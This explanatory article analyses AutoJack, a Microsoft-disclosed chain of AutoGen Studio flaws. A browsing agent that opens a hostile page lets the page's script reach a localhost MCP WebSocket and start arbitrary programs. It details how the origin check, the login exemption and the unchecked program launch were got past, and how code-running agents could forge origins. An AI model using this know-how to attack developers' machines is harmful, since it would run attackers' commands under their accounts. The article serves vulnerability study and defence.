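# AutoJack: Microsoft's June 2026 warning about AI agents that browse untrusted websites

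## What AutoJack is and the terms needed to follow it

AutoJack is a technique for attacking a computer through an AI agent that browses the web on it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a browser or a command line. If the agent opened a hostile web page, code in the page could make the computer start a program of the attacker's choice. Microsoft's Defender security researchers described the technique on 18 June 2026, in a post by Shaked Ilan. The attack relied on three weaknesses in the development version of AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's open-source interface for building and testing agents.

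Security engineers call the result remote code execution, which means an outsider can make someone else's computer run a program the outsider chooses. Here the program would run under the developer's account, so it could reach anything the developer could, including any passwords and access keys on the machine.

Microsoft presented a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that an attack can work, which opened the Windows calculator. AutoGen's maintainers had already corrected the source code, and The Hacker News (2026) wrote that Microsoft had reported no real-world attacks. TechRadar also reported that the flaw was in an early version on GitHub, the site where the developers keep the code, and that the AutoGen team had since fixed it. However, its headline, *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed to deliver RCE payloads*, could easily lead readers to think that attacks were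 already happening.

### A request for a summary

For their test, Microsoft's researchers built a small assistant of the kind a developer might make to summarise web pages. The developer pastes an address into a simple web form and expects a paragraph of text back. The researchers' instruction to the agent amounted to opening the address and summarising what was there.

The assistant is a browsing agent, meaning that it opens the page itself, usually in a browser with no visible window. The browser otherwise works normally. It loads the page and runs its JavaScript, the program code that most modern pages include. A single visit therefore sends the page's text to the language model and runs the page's code on the developer's machine.

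AutoJack works through the attacker's code, which the browser runs when the agent opens a hostile page. This differs from prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Prompt injection can steer the agent to the hostile page, but Microsoft also describes a user who asks for a summary of the wrong address, and an attacker who plants a malicious comment on a legitimate news site. Once the page is open, the code runs without any decision by the language model, so even a model that no injected text could mislead would give no protection at that point.

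In the example, the developer also has AutoGen Studio running on the same computer. The hostile code opens a connection to AutoGen Studio and names a program to start, without having to break out of the browser or take over the agent.

### Localhost, WebSockets and origins

The connection goes to localhost, also called loopback, the address a computer uses to reach services running on itself. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, defines a loopback address as one that only the local device can reach and that leads to a different place on every device.

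This is why developers tend to treat localhost as safe. When a service listens only there, other computers can't connect to it directly. For a tool with a single user, a password can then seem like a pointless nuisance, because anyone who can reach the service is presumably already at the keyboard or running a program on the machine.

That reasoning was flawed long before AI agents existed, because a web browser also sits on the machine and runs code that strangers wrote. Any page can try to make the browser contact addresses that the page's author could not reach from outside. MDN gives the example of a hostile site that uses a visitor's browser to change the settings of their home router, which then redirects them to sites they didn't intend to visit.

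Browser makers have begun to restrict such requests. According to *Intent to Ship*, a Chromestatus notice about planned changes to Google's Chrome browser, version 147 would show a permission prompt when a page tried to open a WebSocket to a local address. A prompt needs a person to read it, and the notice does not cover an agent's browser running with no window and nobody watching.

A WebSocket is a lasting two-way connection between a web page and a server. It lets the server send updates at any moment, so the page doesn't have to keep asking for them. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), the internet standard for these connections, lists chat, games and stock tickers as typical uses. The standard also provides a safeguard against connections from the wrong pages. When a page asks for a WebSocket, the browser attaches an origin, a label for the site that the page came from.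 The server can then refuse any connection whose origin is not on its allowlist, a list of the only things permitted.

AutoGen Studio's developers had added an origin check of this kind, with an allowlist that contained only localhost addresses. If a person opened a hostile site in an ordinary browser tab, the label would name that site and AutoGen Studio would refuse the connection. Microsoft calls this the right control for that situation.

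The protection depends on the browser filling in the label correctly. As Fette and Melnikov point out, a program that connects directly, without a browser, can put any origin in the label. An agent with a tool for running code can do the same, so the check is no real barrier to it.

There is also a problem with Microsoft's account of the browser case. Microsoft says that whatever the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity" because the agent runs on the developer's machine. Under the standard, though, the origin identifies the site that a script came from, regardless of where the browser runs. A page from a stranger's website should therefore keep that site's origin, even in an agent's invisible browser. Microsoft even writes, in the same passage, that the origin is whatever site the agent has visited. Being on the same computer explains how the page's code could reach AutoGen Studio,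 but some further fact is needed to explain how a page on the public internet would pass the origin check.

### The Model Context Protocol

The connection to AutoGen Studio led to the part of the program that handles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. The connection would have mattered much less if it had led to, say, a list of saved conversations. Anthropic, the AI company that launched MCP, presents it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* as a replacement for the custom connections that developers had to write for every new source of data.

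In MCP, the AI application is called a client, and a program that supplies it with data or tools is called a server. The server is often a small program on the same computer as the client. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), defines a local mode in which the client launches the server as a new process and then exchanges messages with it, so starting a program is an ordinary first step in using a local tool. For instance, a developer who wants an agent to browse the web can have AutoGen start a browser-control program as an MCP server. The project's front page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, includes this example, followed by a warning to connect only to trusted MCP servers because they may execute commands on the user's machine.

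So AutoGen Studio needed a way for its user to specify which program to start, and the MCP WebSocket provided it. The WebSocket is a control plane, the part of a system that accepts commands about what the system should run or change. This is convenient for the developer, but it gives anyone else who can use it remote code execution, without needing a memory-handling bug or a stolen password.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers that communicate over the web to check origins, and recommends that servers running locally listen only on localhost. AutoGen Studio's WebSocket was not one of MCP's two standard connection methods, so these rules did not strictly apply to it, but they show that its developers followed accepted practice in checking origins and staying on localhost. The problem was that the MCP connection had no working login check, so its security depended too heavily on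 those two measures.

### The confused deputy

Microsoft describes the agent in AutoJack as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, published in *Operating Systems Review*. The article tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

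Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers wanted the compiler to collect statistics in a file in its own system directory, so they gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

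No single part had malfunctioned. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. It should have used the customer's authority for the debugging file and the company's for the statistics, but the operating system could not distinguish between the two.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but someone might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and the engineers would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did add a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

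Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Instead of typing a name for the output file, the customer gives the compiler a token for it. A customer with no rights to the billing records has no token for them, and so cannot direct the compiler to them.

Hardy observes that the code for writing the debugging output was originally correct and became wrong later, when someone else gave the compiler an additional permission. AutoJack is similar. By Microsoft's account, the origin check was adequate for a person with a browser, but the unchanged check stopped being enough once agents began to browse from the same machine.

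In this comparison, the agent's legitimate power is its position on the developer's computer, where it can reach services that the attacker cannot. The attacker exploits that access by getting the agent to open a page. The name AutoJack comes from the same idea. In Microsoft's words, the attacker "carjacks the browsing agent" and drives it across the localhost boundary into AutoGen Studio.

The comparison is a little loose. In Hardy's story the deputy does the damage itself, but in Microsoft's demonstration the AutoGen Studio process started the calculator, not the agent or its browser. AutoGen Studio therefore fits the term "deputy" at least as well, since it had the authority to start programs as the developer and used it on an outsider's behalf. It seems most accurate to think of two deputies in a row, with the agent supplying access to the machine and AutoGen Studio supplying the power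 to run programs on it. A fix can therefore target either one. A developer can keep the agent away from localhost services, or the makers of those services can require proof of identity for each request. AutoGen's maintainers changed AutoGen Studio.

### AutoGen Studio and its makers' warnings

Microsoft Research released AutoGen, the underlying framework, in September 2023. It lets programmers build applications in which several agents divide up a task. AutoGen Studio adds a graphical interface, so users can do much of this without writing code. *AutoGen Studio*, a paper by its creators, Dibia, Chen and colleagues, describes a tool for prototyping, debugging and evaluating teams of agents. The user drags agents and tools into a team, gives the team a task and watches the resulting messages and actions.

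Microsoft's *Introducing AutoGen Studio* (2024), which announced the first version, reported more than 154,000 downloads of an early release between January and May of that year. It also described a new group of users who could install the tool and wanted to try out ideas quickly but had limited programming skills. Such users may struggle to notice that a local service accepts connections it should refuse. But they are also less likely than professional programmers to look for a development version, which is where the vulnerable code was.

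Microsoft never presented AutoGen Studio as hardened software. The 2024 announcement cautioned that it did not focus on the authentication and other security measures a production system requires. Microsoft's documentation, *AutoGen Studio*, calls it a "research prototype" and tells anyone building a product to use the underlying framework and add the necessary protections. The documentation encourages users to run agents' code inside Docker, which keeps programs in separate containers. It also lists missing safeguards, including rigorous tests against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and controls that limit a model to data its user has permission to see.

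These warnings only partly cover AutoJack. They would be strong grounds for faulting a company that had put AutoGen Studio on a public server, but the developer in Microsoft's scenario uses the tool as intended, to build prototypes on a personal workstation. The general caution about missing security features applies to that developer too, but nothing in it suggests that summarising a web page in one program could let the page's author issue commands to another. Microsoft's June 2026 post is far more specific, and advises against running AutoGen Studio on the same machine as a browsing agent that handles untrusted content.

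By the time of that post, Microsoft had shifted its effort from AutoGen to a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, which it announced on 1 October 2025. Stott (2025), in *Introducing the Microsoft Agent Framework*, described the successor as merging the best of AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit for building agents. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, the maintainer Eric Zhu told existing users that AutoGen would still receive critical bug fixes and security patches, but no significant new features. Microsoft told VentureBeat the same by email, calling this "maintenance mode". On the 2026 version of the project's front page, however, Microsoft describes AutoGen as "community managed going forward", directs new users to the successor and warns that support may be slow.

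Victor Dibia, first author on the AutoGen Studio paper, added the fix for AutoJack to the source code during this period, on 11 March 2026, three months before the public description. Microsoft's commit history shows no other change between 4 October 2025 and that day. The promise of security patches was therefore kept, at least for people who take the code directly from GitHub. Most users instead install packages from PyPI, the public index for Python software. When The Hacker News checked in June, no package there contained the fix yet, although the stable one did not include the vulnerable feature.

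## Microsoft's demonstration: how a web page could start a program

Microsoft's researchers wrote two small programs for the demonstration. One was the summariser, called Web Content Summarizer, a web form built with the Python toolkit Flask. It passed whatever address the user entered to MultimodalWebSurfer, a ready-made AutoGen browsing agent that controls a windowless copy of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. The other program was a web server with a test page that contained little apart from a script.

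The researchers started AutoGen Studio on a workstation, opened the summariser on the same machine and submitted the test page's address. The Windows calculator appeared on the desktop within seconds of the agent's browser loading the page.

Security researchers have long favoured the calculator for demonstrations because it is harmless and viewers can see it open. Microsoft says an attacker could have used the same route to run other commands, within the permissions of the account running AutoGen Studio. That is a reasonable extrapolation, because AutoGen Studio's code handled the calculator the same way as a command shell, a program that lets a user give a computer almost any instruction.

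One successful test is enough to show that the route existed in the build the researchers used. Microsoft's account of this is fairly credible because the flaw was in its own software and it published the relevant lines of code along with its screenshots.

The demonstration does not show how likely the attack was to work against a stranger. The researchers wrote the page, chose the agent, ran a vulnerable build and submitted the address themselves. They also left AutoGen Studio on its default port, the numbered channel a service listens on, so the script could find it without searching. Microsoft does not say how many attempts they made or report any results with other browsers, operating systems or agents. A real attacker would have needed a developer running both the development version of AutoGen Studio and a browsing agent on one machine at the same time, and would then have had to get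 the agent to open the page.

Microsoft expects to see the same pattern in other agent tools. The demonstration only weakly supports this prediction because it involved a single tool. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the prediction, and much of its post describes how customers can use its security products against such attacks. The prediction may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from flaws in other companies' software.

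### Trust in localhost origins

Microsoft traces the result to three weaknesses and classifies each using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the American nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of software mistakes. A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, whatever the product. MITRE also describes how programmers tend to make each mistake, which helps in judging how ordinary AutoGen Studio's flaws were.

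The first weakness Microsoft lists is in the origin check, which admitted only pages from localhost. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data on another, but according to MITRE's *CWE-1385*, this protection does not cover WebSockets. The server therefore needs its own check to decide which pages may connect.

Attacks on WebSocket servers that don't check origins are called cross-site WebSocket hijacking, and they are much older than AI agents. MITRE cites a 2013 article about them by Christian Schneider. Three of the five real flaws MITRE gives as examples involved a WebSocket server on localhost that lacked this check, which let attackers steal a developer's code through an ordinary browser.

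Microsoft classed the flaw as CWE-1385, "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", although AutoGen Studio did validate origins. MITRE's definition is broader than the title. It covers any product that uses a WebSocket and fails to verify properly where a communication comes from, and one of its examples is a game client with a faulty origin check.

If AutoGen Studio had then required a login, the faulty origin check would have let the hostile page open a connection but do nothing more. MITRE recommends several protections for a WebSocket, including an unpredictable token in each request and a login before the connection opens. AutoGen Studio protected its MCP WebSocket with only the origin check.

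### A login check that skipped the MCP routes

A developer could require AutoGen Studio's users to sign in through GitHub, a Microsoft account or Google's Firebase service, or could run the program with no login. The program enforced this choice with middleware, a layer of code that handles each request before it reaches the part of the program that answers it. But the middleware let every request through unchecked on the MCP routes, the addresses within AutoGen Studio that lead to its MCP features.

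The developers had made this exemption deliberately. According to Microsoft, middleware of this type cannot control the opening of a WebSocket the way it controls an ordinary web request. The developers intended the code behind each WebSocket to check the user's login when it accepted the connection, and they noted this in a comment beside the exemption. But the code behind the MCP WebSocket never included the check.

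A careful developer could easily have missed this, because the login screen seemed to protect the whole program. With GitHub or any of the other login services switched on, AutoGen Studio required a login at its ordinary interface but still accepted connections from anyone at the MCP WebSocket.

Microsoft classifies this weakness as "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", where authentication means proof of identity. MITRE's *CWE-306* describes a typical case in which a developer puts a login on a program's main channel, then opens another channel without one, assuming nobody else will use it. AutoGen Studio's case differs slightly because its developers expected other code to do the checking, but it also left a channel without a login. MITRE also advises programmers to use one central login system. AutoGen Studio had one, but the exemption removed its protection from a part of the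 program that could start other programs.

MITRE rates automatic code analysis as having limited effectiveness at finding such gaps, partly because the tools have trouble with custom login systems. They may also raise false alarms about functions that are meant to be open to everyone. A human reviewer who read the comment about later checks and then looked for them would have had a better chance of finding the gap.

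On a single-user workstation, the missing login alone would have done little damage. A working origin check would have blocked connections from hostile web pages. A program already running under the developer's account could have connected, but it could already start other programs without AutoGen Studio.

### A program name taken from the request

The remaining weakness turned a connection into remote code execution. When a connection arrived, AutoGen Studio read from the request which program to start and which options to give it, then started that program. It had no allowlist and did not check whether the program was an MCP server before launching it. The calculator therefore started even though it has nothing to do with MCP.

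AutoGen's front page warns users to connect only to trusted MCP servers. This is sensible advice for a programmer choosing a server, but it offers no protection when a request from someone else's web page specifies the server.

Microsoft classes this weakness as operating system (OS) command injection. The formal title refers to "special elements", which in one form of the mistake are punctuation characters. MITRE's *CWE-78* gives the example of a program that looks up any internet name a user types in. An attacker types a name, then a character that separates commands, then another command. If the program doesn't remove the separator, the computer runs both the lookup and the attacker's command.

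AutoGen Studio had the other form of the mistake, in which outside input selects the entire program. MITRE treats this as a distinct error, in which the programmer never meant untrusted people to reach the command but probably overlooked some way they could supply input. AutoGen Studio fits this description well, because its developers built a way for users to choose MCP servers and did not foresee that a page in an agent's browser might supply the input instead.

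AutoGen Studio needed to restrict who could choose a program, or which programs they could choose. Removing suspicious punctuation would not have stopped Microsoft's test page, because a plain request to open the calculator contains none.

The Hacker News found some independent evidence of this weakness and the missing login when it inspected the code of two test versions of the AutoGen Studio package. The code took the command straight from the request and did not authenticate the caller. The Hacker News does not report repeating Microsoft's demonstration.

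With working origin and login checks, an outsider could not have used the ability to choose which program to start. It would only have been a convenience for the developer, who could already run anything on the machine.

### Why the attack needed all three

Microsoft calls each of the three flaws a reasonable shortcut in a research prototype. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* (Fadilpašić, 2026) similarly describes them as "three minor vulnerabilities" that cause a lot of trouble in combination.

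The unrestricted choice of program seems more serious than "minor", because it determined how much damage an intruder could do. The origin and login checks controlled who got in. If AutoGen Studio had allowed only a short list of approved MCP servers, an intruder who passed both checks could have started one of those, which might still have been a nuisance, but not an arbitrary program.

The combination was easy to overlook because a reviewer looking at either piece of code alone could reasonably have assumed that the rest of the program made it safe. Leaving the MCP routes out of the middleware would have been fine if the WebSocket code had checked logins, and accepting any program name would have been fine if only the developer could send one.

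For a developer who had turned on a login, fixing any one of the three weaknesses should have stopped the attack. Without a login, no part of AutoGen Studio asked for proof of identity, so fixing the login check would have made no difference. The attack would then have depended only on the origin check and the attacker's freedom to choose which program to run. Microsoft does not say which configuration its researchers used, so the evidence for the faulty login exemption comes from the code, and the demonstration may not have tested it.

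### What the agent, the page and AutoGen Studio each did

In the demonstration, the agent only received an address from the form and opened it in its browser, as its instructions required. The page's script then connected to AutoGen Studio and supplied the name of the program to run. AutoGen Studio started the calculator under the developer's account.

A record of the agent's actions would therefore probably look innocent. It would show a request for a summary and a visit to a web page, both of which the user wanted. The computer's own records would show that AutoGen Studio had started the calculator. MITRE notes that in command injection generally, the attacker's activity can seem to come from the application or its owner, because the application executes the command.

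The browser ran the script as it loaded the page, so the language model did not decide whether to open the calculator. Because the test page contained little besides the script, the demonstration does not show how easily text on a page could have misled the model.

The success rate of prompt injection affects how many agents would reach a hostile page, but not what the script does afterwards. Microsoft acknowledges this when describing its prompt injection filter, Prompt Shields, which may catch the attempt to steer an agent but does not intercept the script.

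Microsoft's warning also covers agents that can write and run code. Such an agent's own code would make the connection to AutoGen Studio, so an attacker would first have to get the agent to run suitable code, and the model's resistance to hostile instructions would matter a lot. Microsoft did not demonstrate this case, and its success with a browser does not show how often an attack on a code-running agent would work.

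### The unexplained origin

The least clear step is how the test page's connection passed the origin check. In its walk-through of the attack, Microsoft says the origin is acceptable because the agent's browser is on the same machine as AutoGen Studio.

But a person's browser also runs on the same machine. If that alone were enough to pass the check, a hostile page in an ordinary browser tab would pass too, and the check would be useless even where Microsoft calls it the right control. Some other difference between the two browsers must explain the result, but Microsoft does not identify one.

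Microsoft also says that a script's origin is whatever site the agent visited, which makes the result harder to understand. The write-up gives the test page a made-up internet address, so the origin label should have named that site, which was not on the allowlist. The calculator opened anyway, so AutoGen Studio evidently accepted the connection.

The puzzle doesn't arise for an agent that runs its own code, because that code can put any origin in the label. Microsoft discusses these agents together with browsing agents, but its demonstration relied on a script inside a browser, where the browser fills in the label.

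Press coverage has mostly repeated Microsoft's explanation. The Hacker News wrote that an agent on the same machine "is localhost", so whatever it loads passes the check. BleepingComputer's report, *Microsoft fixes AutoGen Studio flaw that enabled code execution*, said the hostile script "appeared to come from a trusted local source". That wording is closer to how the check works, since the check depends on where a script appears to come from, but it doesn't explain why the script appeared local. The Hacker News's account of its own inspection of the packages mentioned the missing login and the command in the request, but not the origin check.

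Microsoft calls the demonstration a "controlled local proof of concept", but its post does not establish whether the test page came from localhost. AutoGen Studio's allowlist was designed to accept pages that did, so a test with such a page would not show that a page on the public internet could pass the same check. Microsoft could clear this up by publishing the origin label that the agent's browser sent. Knowing which computer served the test page would also help.

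If AutoGen Studio would have refused a page from the public internet, developers who ran the vulnerable build were safer from hostile websites than Microsoft's warning implies. The missing login and the unrestricted choice of program still needed fixing, and they are the two flaws that Microsoft says the maintainers addressed.

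## What the source code and published packages show about who was exposed

The usual installation command for AutoGen Studio fetched a version without the vulnerable code. Developers got the vulnerable code if they requested one of two test versions from PyPI, or downloaded the source from GitHub between about July 2025 and March 2026. Microsoft warned those who had downloaded from GitHub but told PyPI users that this attack could not affect them, which was wrong for anyone using those test versions.

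### Two inspections of different packages

Microsoft downloaded version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, from PyPI and looked for the MCP feature. The package had no file for the MCP routes, and its main program did not load any such routes. Microsoft also searched all 55 Python files for the routes' address and for the name of the object that holds a program's launch settings, and found neither. That seems conclusive for 0.4.2.2, since AutoJack can't work without the MCP WebSocket.

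The Hacker News downloaded two other packages from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable WebSocket in both. These are pre-releases, or test versions, which the installer fetches only if the user switches on pre-releases or requests one by its exact version number. A plain installation therefore still produced 0.4.2.2.

Both findings can be true because they concern different files. But Microsoft concluded too much from its own inspection when it wrote that the vulnerable feature was "never included" in a PyPI release and that the code "never shipped in a published package". depscope's *autogenstudio*, a page from a service that rates software packages, counted 129 versions in May 2026, and inspecting one of them can't show what the others contain. Even if "release" is taken to mean a stable release, "published package" includes the pre-releases, which anyone could download.

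The finding about the pre-releases comes only from The Hacker News's inspection, but others can easily check it because the outlet gave exact version numbers and both packages were still on PyPI at the time. The download statistics page *autogenstudio* on pepy.tech also lists 0.4.3.dev2 as the newest version on PyPI, so there is little doubt that the maintainers published it.

Microsoft also contradicts itself. When explaining the login gap, it attributes the faulty code to "the version on PyPI" and says its table of protected and unprotected routes holds for "the released package". Yet the code it prints includes the address of the MCP routes, which Microsoft's search did not find anywhere in 0.4.2.2. The printed code must therefore come from another version. The researchers may have copied it from a pre-release, in which case they had evidence against their own statement about PyPI, or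 they may have copied it from GitHub and described its source loosely.

The mistake made no practical difference to most people, because the installer gave them version 0.4.2.2. It mattered to those who had deliberately installed a pre-release, perhaps to try the MCP feature, because they could read Microsoft's assurance about PyPI and reasonably conclude that they didn't need to act.

An ordinary upgrade probably wouldn't have helped them either, since 0.4.3.dev2 counts as newer than 0.4.2.2. They could go back by specifically requesting 0.4.2.2, which would remove the MCP feature. Or they could take the repaired source code from GitHub, as The Hacker News advised.

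### Almost eight months on GitHub

Microsoft says the GitHub version was vulnerable from when the "MCP plugin" was added until the flaw was fixed, but it doesn't give either date. The project's public records show both, though the date the plugin was added is less certain than the date of the fix.

Microsoft identifies the fix as b047730, the shortened ID of a commit, or saved change to the source code. AutoGen's commit log lists b0477309d2 as pull request 7362, by Victor Dibia, and dates it 11 March 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes. This one went into the main branch, the shared copy of the code that the developers keep up to date.

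The vulnerable feature probably arrived with pull request 6736, "Update AGS (Support Workbenches ++)", which Dibia also wrote and which entered the main branch on 16 July 2025. AGS is AutoGen Studio, and "workbench" is AutoGen's term for a set of tools that an agent can use, such as those an MCP server provides. The title doesn't mention a WebSocket, so the evidence for this pull request is circumstantial. An earlier copy of Microsoft's code shows it as the latest change to AutoGen Studio then, and a week after the change the maintainers published 0.4.3.dev2, which contains the vulnerable WebSocket.

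If the maintainers built that package from the main branch, the WebSocket was in the branch by 23 July. It could have been there before 16 July. The Hacker News also found the WebSocket in 0.4.3.dev1 but does not say when that version came out.

| Date | Event | Days since 16 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | Pull request 6736, which probably added the MCP WebSocket, enters the main branch | 0 |
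| 23 July 2025 | The maintainers publish 0.4.3.dev2 on PyPI | 7 |
| 30 September 2025 | The maintainers raise AutoGen's version number to 0.7.5 | 76 |
| 4 October 2025 | The main branch receives its last change before the repair | 80 |
| 11 March 2026 | Pull request 7362 repairs the main branch | 238 |
| 18 June 2026 | Microsoft describes AutoJack publicly | 337 |

Based on these dates, the main branch was vulnerable for 238 days, almost eight months. Counting from the publication of 0.4.3.dev2 instead gives 231 days, so the uncertain starting date matters little unless the code was much older.

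Press reports gave a different impression. BleepingComputer wrote in *Microsoft fixes AutoGen Studio flaw that enabled code execution* that developers who built the tool from GitHub were affected for a "short period". Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches AutoGen Studio Bug Chain That Allowed Arbitrary Command Execution* called it a "brief development period", and TechRadar said the problem was in "early GitHub builds". Microsoft had mentioned only a "window" and had not said how long it was.

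Microsoft's records show that the first version of the rewritten AutoGen Studio entered the source code in November 2024, sixteen months before the repair. The flaw was present for eight months, about half of that period. The vulnerable code was the newest available until March 2026, so the affected builds were not especially early ones.

The maintainers did work on security during this time. AutoGen's commit history shows that on 18 September 2025 Eric Zhu added security warnings and made Docker the default for running agents' code from the command line. But that change covered code that agents run, and the MCP WebSocket could start a program without going through an agent. Two weeks later Zhu added the notice about AutoGen's maintenance status.

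Microsoft's description of the affected group as people who built from the main branch is probably too narrow as well. Some developers use numbered releases instead, because the main branch changes without warning. AutoGen's release notes for version 0.7.0 include pull request 6736, and the last release was 0.7.5 in September 2025, according to theorydelta, a guide to AI development tools. Each release on GitHub comes with a snapshot of the whole project, including AutoGen Studio's folder, so the snapshots from 0.7.0 to 0.7.5 very likely contain the flaw. Anyone who downloaded 0.7.5 after the repair would still have got the old code. AutoGen's framework packages on PyPI use the same numbers, but AutoGen Studio is a separate package there.

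The 238 days also cover only the period when new downloads were vulnerable. A developer could stay exposed for longer, because source code on a computer doesn't change until someone updates it. A developer who downloaded AutoGen Studio in August 2025 and never updated it would still have had the flaw when Microsoft published its warning, and would have it now.

Such a developer couldn't tell from the version number whether their copy was repaired. Microsoft gives the repaired code's version as 0.7.2, but its file listing shows that the project file containing this number last changed on 6 August 2025. Vulnerable copies from the following seven months have the same number. The reliable test is whether the copy includes the repair commit.

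Developers who update have reason to take the newest code rather than that commit. On 25 March 2026, two weeks after the repair, Dibia added another restriction, which lets AutoGen Studio load certain components only from trusted sources. Microsoft does not connect this change with AutoJack, but it may block another way to make the tool run unwanted code.

Microsoft waited 99 days after the repair before describing the attack. Security researchers usually delay publication so that users can install a fix first, but the maintainers published no fixed package during this delay, so people with a pre-release gained little from it. People who used the code on GitHub could update, but the pull request's title was only a modest hint that they should. It began with "Improve AutoGen Studio" and listed the removal of an older way to add tools before the hardening of the WebSocket.

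### Estimating how many people had the vulnerable code

Nobody has published a count of vulnerable installations, but PyPI download statistics give a rough sense of scale. In June 2026, pepy.tech showed about 91,000 downloads of AutoGen Studio over the previous quarter. Version 0.4.2.2, which lacks the MCP feature, had 30,600 of them, or 33.6%. The next most downloaded version was the much older 0.1.5, with 4,200.

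Neither pre-release was among the eight most downloaded versions. The eighth had about 1,700 downloads, so the two pre-releases had at most about 3,400 between them, under 4% of the total. The real number was probably much lower. pepy.tech groups the remaining versions together, with 43,000 downloads. If depscope's count of 129 versions is right, about 120 versions shared those downloads, an average of roughly 350 each, or 700 for the pair.

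Even 700 downloads over three months could come from fewer than 700 people, because pepy.tech's figures include downloads by continuous integration systems, which automatically test a program whenever its developers change it. These systems often reinstall all of a program's components for each test, so a single team can produce hundreds of downloads without anyone opening AutoGen Studio. Other automated services copy every version of every package on PyPI. A good part of this traffic is probably automatic, since it's unlikely that hundreds of people in one quarter wanted a typical obsolete version of AutoGen Studio.

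A download count can also be lower than the number of users. A company may download a package once and distribute it to staff from an internal server, and someone who installed a pre-release in 2025 could have kept using it without appearing in the 2026 figures.

This last possibility is the biggest weakness in the estimate. pepy.tech's figures by version cover spring 2026, but 0.4.3.dev2 came out in July 2025, and developers keen to try new features would mostly have installed it in the first few weeks. pepy.tech also gives a total of about 1.16 million downloads since the package first appeared, but this combines every version, so it doesn't show how many people tried the pre-releases when they were new.

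There is even less evidence about people who used the source code. BleepingComputer based its description of the project's popularity on its GitHub page, which showed over 59,000 stars (bookmarks) and almost 9,000 forks (users' own copies of the project on the site). These figures are poor evidence of how many people were running a vulnerable copy, because they cover all of AutoGen, in which AutoGen Studio is one folder, and people can star or fork a project without running it.

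The number was probably fairly small. Microsoft recommends PyPI to anyone who doesn't plan to modify the source code, and building from source takes more work. The developer has to install extra tools for large files and for JavaScript, then build the web interface separately, which Microsoft warns requires some familiarity with React, a toolkit for making interfaces.

Still, developers had a good reason to build from the main branch, because the stable package didn't have MCP support. Microsoft addresses its advice on updating to people who build from that branch "for MCP support". Developers who wanted to connect their agents to more tools may also have been more likely than average to run a browsing agent on the same machine, which the attack required.

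This evidence suggests that the people who ran the vulnerable code numbered in the hundreds or low thousands, and that only some of them ran a browsing agent beside it. The estimate is a guess, and it could be too low if there was a large burst of interest in the summer of 2025. But it seems safe to say that the vulnerable group was a small fraction of AutoGen Studio's users.

### How the repair works

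The old code took the choice of program from the same request that opened the WebSocket. The repair splits this into two steps.

First, AutoGen Studio's interface sends the launch settings, meaning the program's name and options, in an ordinary web request. AutoGen Studio stores them on the server under a universally unique identifier, a long code that is very unlikely to occur twice. The interface then opens the WebSocket and sends only the identifier. AutoGen Studio looks up the matching settings, removes them from its list and starts the program, so each identifier works only once. It closes any connection that presents an unknown identifier. According to a comment in the new code, which Microsoft quotes, the aim is to stop attackers from supplying their own launch settings when they open the connection.

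The other change is that the login middleware no longer exempts the MCP routes. It still exempts two groups of routes, including the one for AutoGen Studio's other WebSockets.

These changes depend on each other. The middleware can't properly control the opening of a WebSocket, but it can control an ordinary web request, which is now how the program is chosen. When login is switched on, an outsider can't complete that request and so has no valid identifier to present when opening the WebSocket.

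The fix is less complete for developers who run AutoGen Studio without a login. API Evangelist, a site that profiles software interfaces, describes the login feature as experimental and off by default. Without a login, sending the MCP routes through the login check adds no protection, so protection depends on the two-step process.

That may still be enough to stop a hostile web page. Browsers sometimes let a page send a request to another site, but they normally stop it from reading the reply. If AutoGen Studio creates the identifier and returns it in the reply, a hostile page could at most store some launch settings, because it wouldn't learn the identifier needed to use them. Microsoft says the attack does not work on current builds, but it doesn't say where the identifier comes from or whether it tested the fix with the login switched off.

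An agent that runs its own code can make requests without a browser and read the replies, so on a machine with no login it could in principle complete both steps just as the real interface does. Microsoft mentions neither a list of approved programs nor a change to the origin check in the repaired version. Anyone who completes both steps can apparently still start any program.

### No patched package, CVE number or correction

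As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the maintainers have released a repaired package on PyPI or withdrawn the two pre-releases. Microsoft's PyPI page still offered 0.4.2.2 in April, a month after the repair. The Hacker News found no repaired package in June, and API Evangelist's profile, scored on 17 August, gives 0.4.2.2 as the current release. The profile also lists MCP routes among AutoGen Studio's features, although Microsoft found none in that version. A developer who read the profile could easily and mistakenly conclude that the stable package was vulnerable, whereas Microsoft's statement encourages the opposite mistake.

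AutoJack also appears to have no CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw its own number, whereas the CWE numbers in Microsoft's post identify general types of mistake. The Hacker News cites CVE numbers for two related flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, but none for AutoJack. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. It may have thought a number unnecessary for code it believed had never left development, but the pre-releases weaken that reasoning.

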